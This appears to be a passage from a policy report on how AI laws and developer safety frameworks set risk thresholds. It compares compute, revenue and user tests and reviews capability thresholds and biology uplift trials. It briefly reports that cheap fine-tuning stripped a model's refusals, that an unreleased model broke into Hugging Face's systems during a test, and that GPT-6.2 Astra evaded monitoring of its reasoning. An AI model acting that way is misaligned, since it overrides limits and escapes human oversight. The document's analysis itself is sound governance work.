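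Under the revenue test in these laws, small developers have fewer duties but are not exempt. In Illinois, every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework from 2028, defining their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and pay for outside audits.

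Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a developer knows on 1 January which class it will be in for the year. But revenue measures what the developer can afford and gives a regulator almost no information about the model. A laboratory could live on investors' money through 2028, release the world's most capable model in January 2029 and earn $2 billion that year, yet it would not become a large frontier developer in Illinois until January 2030. This weakness matters because investors have put billions of dollars into AI laboratories that had no product to sell.

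The Illinois text counts a modified model's original training toward its total compute. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly, the result therefore appears to be a frontier model. It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer, since it supplied almost none of the computing power. The European guidelines settle the equivalent question with the one-third rule.

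The laws differ more in how their definitions can change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. The department should aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The Illinois emergency management agency must publish a yearly report from January 2029, including any updates it recommends. New York gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which reports annually. In California and Illinois, only the legislature can act on the recommendations, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figures itself. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which suggests that the definitions will already need updating when the first recommendations arrive.

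### Regulating the developer instead of the model

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group opened a draft to public comment in March 2025 and published the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. It sorts thresholds by what they describe:

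- the developer, for example its number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, for example its training compute;
- the model itself, for example its results on benchmarks;
- the model's impact, for example its number of commercial users.

The report compares these types by how early they can be determined, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can verify them. Compute can be determined early and is easy to measure, whereas benchmark results are available only after training and user numbers only after release. The experts considered compute the most attractive cost measure but recommended combining it with others for most purposes. They were sceptical of generic thresholds based on the developer. A headcount threshold, for example, would cover a supermarket chain that trains a modest model but exclude a highly capable laboratory of 80 people.

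MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, to build its findings into SB 53. The law applies a developer criterion only in addition to a compute threshold, so it does not cover a large company, such as a supermarket, that trains no model above that threshold. It also does not cover a small laboratory whose model stays below 10^26 operations.

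In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that regulation focus mainly on the developer. It could apply, for example, to companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Much of the danger, in their view, comes from how a company secures its models, what it uses them for internally and whether it acts on its own test results. They argued that rules for individual models handle these practices badly, because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

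Like other organisation-level rules, a research spending test avoids most disputes over how to count compute, but it creates others, such as whether the cost of a data centre that also serves customers counts as research. A company can also spend a billion dollars on advertising algorithms that endanger nobody, so the regulator still needs some test of what the company builds.

The harder objection to a size test is that a smaller developer could build a capable model cheaply. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research. The company spent more than that overall, but a developer spending well under $1 billion a year could plausibly come close to the frontier. Adding a model trigger as a backstop would meet the objection but bring back some of the accounting. Without one, a size test works only as long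 as dangerous capabilities remain expensive to develop.

Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would also set tiered duties by developer size and create a uniform national standard. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in Congress on 23 July 2026.

### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act left the compute threshold to an enforcement decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT released a draft decree in September 2025 that set it at 10^26 operations. The ministry cited the US figure among its reasons, although the federal order behind that figure was no longer in force. Under the draft, a system also had to meet standards that the minister would announce in light of technical progress and risk.

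CCIA (2025), an American trade association for computer and communications companies, asked the ministry to drop compute as a criterion and assess what systems can do. It conceded that the duties were "not onerous" and resembled what companies already did voluntarily, but objected that DeepSeek-V3 would escape them despite being comparable to models that the decree would catch. V3 does fall below the threshold. It has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. CCIA considered this discriminatory towards American companies and possibly a breach of Korea's trade commitments. That claim goes too far, since the threshold applies to every company and American ones are caught because they train the largest models, but the example of V3 is still a good argument against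 relying on compute.

As a fallback, CCIA asked for the threshold to apply to models rather than systems, so that a company would not have to repeat the same assessment for every product built on one model. It also wanted fine-tuned versions excluded, the figure reviewed periodically, and the further criteria written into the decree instead of lower-level guidelines. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, similarly called the compute threshold blunt and argued for oversight based on performance instead.

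The formal comment period ran for 40 days, to 22 December 2025. Safety duties were among the five issues that drew the most comment, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). Two days after the period closed, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the obligations but promised flexible enforcement.

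The decree took effect with the law on 22 January 2026. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, lists three conditions in Article 24, all of which a system must meet. The system must have taken at least 10^26 operations to train, use cutting-edge AI technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. CCIA therefore seems to have got one of its fallback requests, that the decree set out the criteria. Digital Policy Alert's *President Signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records no safety provisions in the signed decree, but Shin & Kim's account is more credible because it cites the provisions by article number.

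Providers of such systems must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system and submit the results to the minister. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model anywhere met the criteria. That is surprising, because Epoch AI had estimated Grok-3's compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations the year before. Either the ministry distrusted such estimates or the other two conditions excluded the model. If the conditions excluded it, they matter more than the compute threshold, and a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its technology is "cutting-edge".

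Korea instead uses revenue and user numbers to determine which foreign providers must appoint a local representative, who submits the safety results. A provider with no Korean office must appoint one if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million), or more than a million daily Korean users. These criteria don't affect the safety test itself. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won (about $20,300), and the ministry promised at least a year without fines.

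### Counting users

User numbers matter more in the EU. When the Commission decides whether to classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, it must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. Five describe the model: its parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The other two describe its reach. One is its impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the other is its number of registered end-users.

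The threshold of 10,000 business customers creates a presumption only about a model's reach, which does not settle the model's classification by itself. It would be far too low as an automatic trigger, because a modest software company can have that many customers.

Reach is a sensible measure for harms that grow with use. If a model gives subtly bad medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, ten million conversations produce 100 cases and ten thousand probably produce none. Reach is a poor measure for the risk of a biological weapon, where one capable user is enough. It also can't be measured before release, and the count depends on who registers the users. A provider that sells through 50 resellers with 1,000 customers each may have only 50 registered business users of its own. If anyone can download the model, there may be no register.

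### Whether open-weight models need a separate line

Existing laws mostly treat open-weight models the same as other models, or more leniently. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Illinois defines deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying, which covers downloadable models as well as chatbots. In the OECD survey, private-sector respondents opposed separate thresholds for open models, while other respondents mildly favoured them. Respondents were not asked whether the thresholds for open models should be higher or lower.

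The 2023 executive order also required the Commerce Department to consult on these models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions at that time nor ruled out a future need for them. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, but set no threshold for acting.

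People who want a stricter threshold for open-weight models argue first that release is permanent. A company can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained a small set of added parameters in Meta's model with one graphics chip and less than $200. Afterwards, the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests.

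A capability threshold normally lets a developer release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. If anyone can remove the safeguards, no open release can meet that condition, and the threshold in effect bans the open release of any model that crosses it. Developers might avoid this by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than earlier safeguards had. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method does not protect against a user who has the documents and needs help understanding them.

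Opponents of stricter rules for open models ask how much risk these models add to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that existing research was insufficient to answer this for most kinds of misuse. A ban would also forfeit the benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to anyone, and small companies can build products without depending on a few large suppliers. And a national rule would not stop people from downloading models released in other countries.

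The risk added by releasing a model's weights is the right thing to measure, but the comparison needs a fixed starting point. If regulators compare each release with the open models already available, ten successive releases can each add very little risk but together add a great deal. Comparing open and closed models by their scores on a biology test can also understate the added risk, because a closed model that refuses to help with a pathogen gives an amateur less help than an equally scoring open model with its refusals removed.

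Much depends on how quickly open models catch up with the best closed models. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that they were about a year behind. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated four to eight months. These estimates use different methods, and a developer that trains towards popular benchmarks can look closer to the frontier than it is. The estimates therefore do not establish the lag for any particular dangerous skill.

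A short lag between closed and open models weakens the case for strict safeguards on closed models alone, because a similar capability may soon be available without any. Governments can also use closed models as a warning. If a closed model crosses a capability threshold in January and open models trail by six months, public health agencies have until about July to prepare, or longer if something delays the open release.

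A lower compute threshold for open models would burden the many that are harmless. It would be better to hold open models to the same capability threshold as other models but test them with their safeguards removed, since anyone with the weights can remove them. The developer would have to run these tests before release, because the weights cannot be recalled afterwards.

### One developer under three laws

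Suppose a San Francisco company called Larkspur trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^25 operations. It earned $300 million last year, all from AI, and has 15,000 business customers in the EU and no office in Korea. Four steps follow:

| Step | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur releases the model (8 × 10^25) | Presumed systemic risk | No frontier duties | Must appoint a representative; no safety duties |
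| Reinforcement learning raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26 | No change | Frontier developer: model report and incident reports | Meets the compute condition; the other two are open to argument |
| A retailer with $20 billion in revenue last year buys Larkspur | No change | Large frontier developer: safety framework as well | No change |
| Larkspur distils the model into an open-weight one (4 × 10^24) | No presumption for the new model, but the Commission could designate it | New model is not a frontier model | New model fails the compute condition |

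The retailer's purchase changes Larkspur's duties in California, although the model is the same. The distilled model changes what the public can do, but no automatic trigger applies to it. New York's original rule on distillation probably would not have covered it either, because the rule started at $5 million and the model cost about $2.8 million to train at Heim and Koessler's prices. The Commission could still designate the distilled model under Annex XIII, but Larkspur's 15,000 registered customers use the larger model, and people who download the smaller one do not have to register.

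## How capability thresholds are written

Training compute, revenue and user numbers are proxies for what a model can do. A capability threshold describes that ability directly, so it must define a danger precisely enough for other people to tell whether a model poses it. AI companies have written most of these thresholds so far, in their own safety policies, and the EU's Code of Practice also leaves this task to them.

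### From a harm to a threshold

The first step is to choose a harm. Under its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be possible to track the capability with tests. The harm must be new, meaning the same attacker could not have caused it with older tools, such as those of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

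A developer might worry about criminals who shut down hospital computers for ransom. Criminals already do this to single hospitals, so that harm is neither new nor severe enough to meet the criteria. Attacks on hundreds of hospitals in the same week might meet all five.

The next step is the threat model, which sets out who the attackers are and what they have to do. For example, a gang with ordinary computing skills might have to complete four steps for each hospital network: pick a suitable target (95% chance of success), find a way in (2%), spread through the network (50%) and disable the systems before anyone notices (80%). Multiplying these invented figures gives the gang a 0.76% chance of success per attempt.

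The developer then looks for the bottleneck. A model that made the gang perfect at picking targets would raise its overall chance of success only from 0.76% to 0.8%. A model that raised its chance of breaking in from 2% to 40% would raise the overall chance to 15.2%, twenty times the original. The threshold should therefore concern breaking in. A first draft might read: "The model enables people with ordinary computing skills to break into well-defended hospital networks without expert help." The developer still has to settle how often the break-in must succeed, what counts as well defended, and which tools the people would have had anyway.

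The last step is to attach safeguards. If gangs make 100 attempts a year, the model raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.76 to 15.2. Safeguards that block the model's help in 95% of attempts bring this down to about 1.5, which is still double the number without the model. To keep the increase under 10%, they would have to work in about 99.5% of attempts. Developers rarely include figures like these in their thresholds, partly because the inputs would be guesses, but without such figures it is hard to say how good the safeguards need to be.

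A capability threshold is only as good as the threat model behind it. If gangs can buy stolen passwords, the ability to break into systems isn't what limits their attacks, and the developer is tracking the wrong skill. Respondents to the OECD's survey thought experts lack a shared threat model for many risks, so two careful developers could easily set different thresholds for the same harm.

### How the developers word them

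OpenAI uses two capability levels. A model reaches High if it significantly expands existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of creating a qualitatively new route. The company applies both levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 when it classifies models. CB-1 covers known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Other thresholds cover AI systems that automate research and those that could sabotage the organisations relying on them.

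Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its framework of September 2025 applied them to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might evade human control. Companies mostly watch the same dangers, as METR's comparison of their policies also found, but their wording differs more. These are the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds for biological and chemical weapons:

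| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
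| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one if the model runs the equipment itself | Enough to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the full engineering or synthesis cycle without a human | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Enough to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |

The baseline in the last column can decide how a model is classified. In a hypothetical trial, 5% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 20% with chatbots already on the market, and 22% with a new model. The new model more than quadruples the 2021 success rate, so by that baseline it is surely High. But it adds only two percentage points over existing chatbots, and a developer could argue that this does not "significantly help" anyone. OpenAI rules out that argument by fixing the baseline at 2021, while Anthropic's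 CB-1 leaves the baseline open.

Even with a fixed baseline, someone has to decide how large an increase is "meaningful" or "significant", and neither company gives a figure. Anthropic is more exact about CB-2, describing the team as one with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But the test is whether the model can "functionally substitute" for a rare specialist, and a developer cannot reasonably check this by having a team build a novel weapon.

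In Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, by contrast, a model reached the biological threshold if it helped actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This ties the threshold closely to what people care about, but nobody can apply it without estimating the harm, a difficulty that capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

Thresholds for automated AI research include numbers. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if the rate of progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research, or if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

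Anthropic clarified what it meant by "double" in April 2026 after readers questioned the wording. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. By double that rate, Anthropic means two normal years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an eighteenfold one (2 × 9). Applying the definition still requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

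A reasonable argument for loose wording is that a number chosen too early may measure the wrong thing and give developers a target to tune for. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Loose wording would matter less if someone other than the developer interpreted it, but currently the developer usually decides both what "significantly" means and whether its own model fits the description.

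### The safeguards attached

OpenAI's two levels differ in when safeguards must be in place. A High model needs them before release, along with security controls during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For all three kinds of Critical capability, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done when it set the threshold.

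OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse of High-capability models to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this standard "super vague" and points out that it would fit any dangerous capability. The criticism is right, though OpenAI lists examples of safeguards in an appendix. A developer could meet the standard as written and still disagree with its critics about how much risk remains.

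Anthropic used to attach a named package of protections to each threshold. An earlier version of its policy required ASL-3 protections, a set of measures against misuse and theft, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons of mass destruction. The current policy instead lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold, those Anthropic itself plans to adopt and those it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

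Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most at the more dangerous threshold, CB-2. For a model above CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry secure such models even against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require the fourth of five security levels on a scale by the think tank RAND. Crossing CB-2 would therefore change Anthropic's own obligations less than someone who read only the threshold might expect.

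Under the industry recommendations, developers must also give "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, rather than follow a fixed list of measures. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

### What the Code of Practice leaves to providers

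The EU's Code of Practice turns this company practice into a way of complying with the law. Providers that sign it define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though providers may add other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Providers then explain how they use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, providers may set other criteria. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but it does not specify where any tier begins.

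According to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024), the Commission received almost 430 submissions before drafting began on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied to take part in the drafting. Chairs appointed by the AI Office published the first draft in November 2024 and two more by March 2025. The Commission had hoped to finish by April, but the final text appeared in July.

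Commenters had two weeks to respond to the first draft of the Code of Practice. The AI Office's survey form for that round, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked them to rate each measure on a four-point scale, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They had 2,000 characters to explain a rating on transparency or copyright, but only 500 for one on systemic risk. In 500 characters, a commenter could ask for fixed tiers but could hardly propose and defend one.

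The AI Office kept the answers confidential, so it is unclear how many participants wanted the regulator to set the tiers, or whether companies and civil society disagreed on this. The wording and structure changed between drafts, but every draft had providers define their own tiers. Respondents to the OECD's survey had strongly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone. The Code partly addresses this objection by requiring providers to justify their choices to the AI Office.

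*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (Centre for the Governance of AI, October 2026) finds that providers still have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks. They use different methods and baselines, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results. The paper recommends that providers map each capability threshold to a named response and report uplift in a standard format. It does not recommend that the regulator set the thresholds, although some of its proposals would need new guidance or a revised Code.

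Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, considers it "overly optimistic" to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements, and require developers to record what they decided at each one. This would make it harder to present a choice about acceptable risk as a technical result. But it would not limit those choices, so a provider could openly set a very high tier and still meet her requirements.

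A similar consultation in the United States made less progress. In July 2024, NIST published AI 800-1, draft voluntary guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which let developers decide how much misuse risk to tolerate. After receiving more than 70 comments, NIST issued a second draft in January 2025 that made the threat models more specific, with separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The new draft also put more emphasis on the risk a model adds to what people can already do, but it still set no common level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

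### Classifying models in 2025 and 2026

When developers began classifying models as dangerous, they mostly did so as a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High in biology that July. By December OpenAI was planning as though every new model might be High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

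Precautionary classification lowers a threshold in practice. The threshold is written as a capability the model has, but the developer treats the model as having reached it if nobody can show that the capability is absent. This is sensible when tests are poor, because the developer bears the burden of its own uncertainty. But an outsider who reads that a model is classified as High may not know whether the developer found the capability or just couldn't rule it out.

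OpenAI went through both stages with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the unreleased model. It had rated all earlier models High at most. It introduced stricter security for work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not yet comply. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

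A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published strong evidence. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and had chained flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI's summary matches the first condition, but the evidence covers a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many". OpenAI also described the ability as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a little easier to satisfy than "without human intervention".

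In this case, OpenAI read its own loosely worded threshold broadly and accepted delay as a result. A company that wanted to avoid the delay could have insisted that two kinds of system are not many. Vague wording therefore doesn't always produce lenient classifications, but it makes them depend on the company's willingness to be strict, which may be weaker when a competitor is about to release something.

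In November, OpenAI rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical and at first offered it only to selected security teams, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. On 17 November the company published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on two general models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as rating both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to outsiders with a High rating for self-improvement. The reviewer doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident" about that.

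OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale two weeks after restricting GPT-6 Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* describes the two models' cyber capabilities as comparable and concludes that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. That may be an overstatement, since OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2, and GPT-6 Cyber, as a model for vetted professionals, presumably refuses less. Still, the public could infer very little from the Critical label about who would be able to use a model.

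OpenAI also has no cyber level above Critical, so a model far more capable than Astra would get the same rating. This may cause a problem under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, because signatories that use tiers must have at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI would have to add a tier for cyberattacks or rely on other criteria.

Anthropic's thresholds were further apart in biology. In September 2026 it classified Claude Opus 5.5 as above CB-1 but below CB-2. This meant the company judged that the model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a known type of weapon, but could not replace a leading specialist in developing a new one. A model that saves a capable team a year of work but still leaves it needing the specialist would fall below CB-2, and so would one that barely helps the team.

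### Developers rewriting their own thresholds

Companies often revise the policies that contain these thresholds. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most experts in the OECD's survey wanted periodic updates, so frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. The direction in which the thresholds move matters, and so does whether a model was close to one at the time.

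Some of Anthropic's changes have raised or narrowed the thresholds. The earlier version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the two weapons thresholds in the current table cover only chemical and biological ones. The earlier version also had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, whereas the current one requires a model to replace the entire research staff or the pace of progress to double. The older threshold would have given earlier warning, though Anthropic can reasonably argue that automating one junior job is not a catastrophe. Anthropic also notes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

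OpenAI cut its capability levels to two in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it explained that each level would now correspond to specific commitments. It also moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through usage rules and misuse investigations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that this meant the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it. A company's list of dangers appears to reflect its own judgement as much as any settled view of the evidence.

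In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. By then, OpenAI had said that Astra might be Critical, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems during a test. A developer learns most about its thresholds when a model reaches one, so OpenAI had good reason to improve them at that point. It also had the most to gain from loosening them then, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive was behind the rewrite.

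One proposal is to set thresholds on a scale that all developers share. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The industry would set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

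Perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens, so it is less objective than it may seem beside a phrase like "significantly help". Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of 1 in 2^40. If one splits the passage into 10 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(40/10), or 16. If the other splits it into 20, its perplexity is 2^(40/20), or 4. The second model appears far better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Developers could correct for this by scoring per character, but they would have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

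OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Training compute also misses those gains, but perplexity is harder to verify for now because OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

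The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. That condition could already matter, because OpenAI had reported two weeks earlier that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor did. The proposal gives no perplexity value for the limit and leaves open who would enforce it.

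## How a crossing is measured, and why results are disputed

Testing directly whether a model helps amateurs make a pandemic virus would be too dangerous, so a developer has to choose a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. It then gets the best performance it can out of the model, scores the result, and judges what the score implies about the real danger. Competent evaluators can disagree at every step.

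### From a test to a verdict

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model. Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its work. They adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, look for runs in which it cheated or ran short of tokens, and have several people review the suspicious ones. The process takes at least a week or two, even though computers do the basic scoring.

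One genuine success on such a test shows that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused or held back, or the scaffold may have been poor, the token allowance too small or the task faulty.

Chance also makes it harder to rule out a capability. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could have a true success rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% rate would be enough for an attacker who can repeat the attempt a thousand times. The 300 failures would also cover only the scaffold and token allowance that the evaluator used.

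### Trials with novices

Biological thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps people, and an uplift study measures this most directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this type in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

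For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus that is not known to cause disease. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These results show no apparent benefit from the models, but nine successes in total are too few to show much. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates it observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

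Other results favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks pooled together estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

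If a developer had defined "significantly help" as doubling a novice's chance of success, the trial could not have settled whether the models had crossed that threshold, because 2 lies inside the interval. With a threshold of a fivefold increase, the trial would have been good evidence that the models had not crossed it, at least for the models and novices tested.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image. The trial also left out some obstacles, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

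The trial still gives serious reason for caution about written exams. Leading models were beating experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Specialists and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. A ministry that relied on the 200-question exam imagined at the start would probably have overestimated how much the models helped novices. But the exam takes days, whereas the trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February. A duty that depended on such a trial would usually take effect after the model was on the market.

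### Simulated networks

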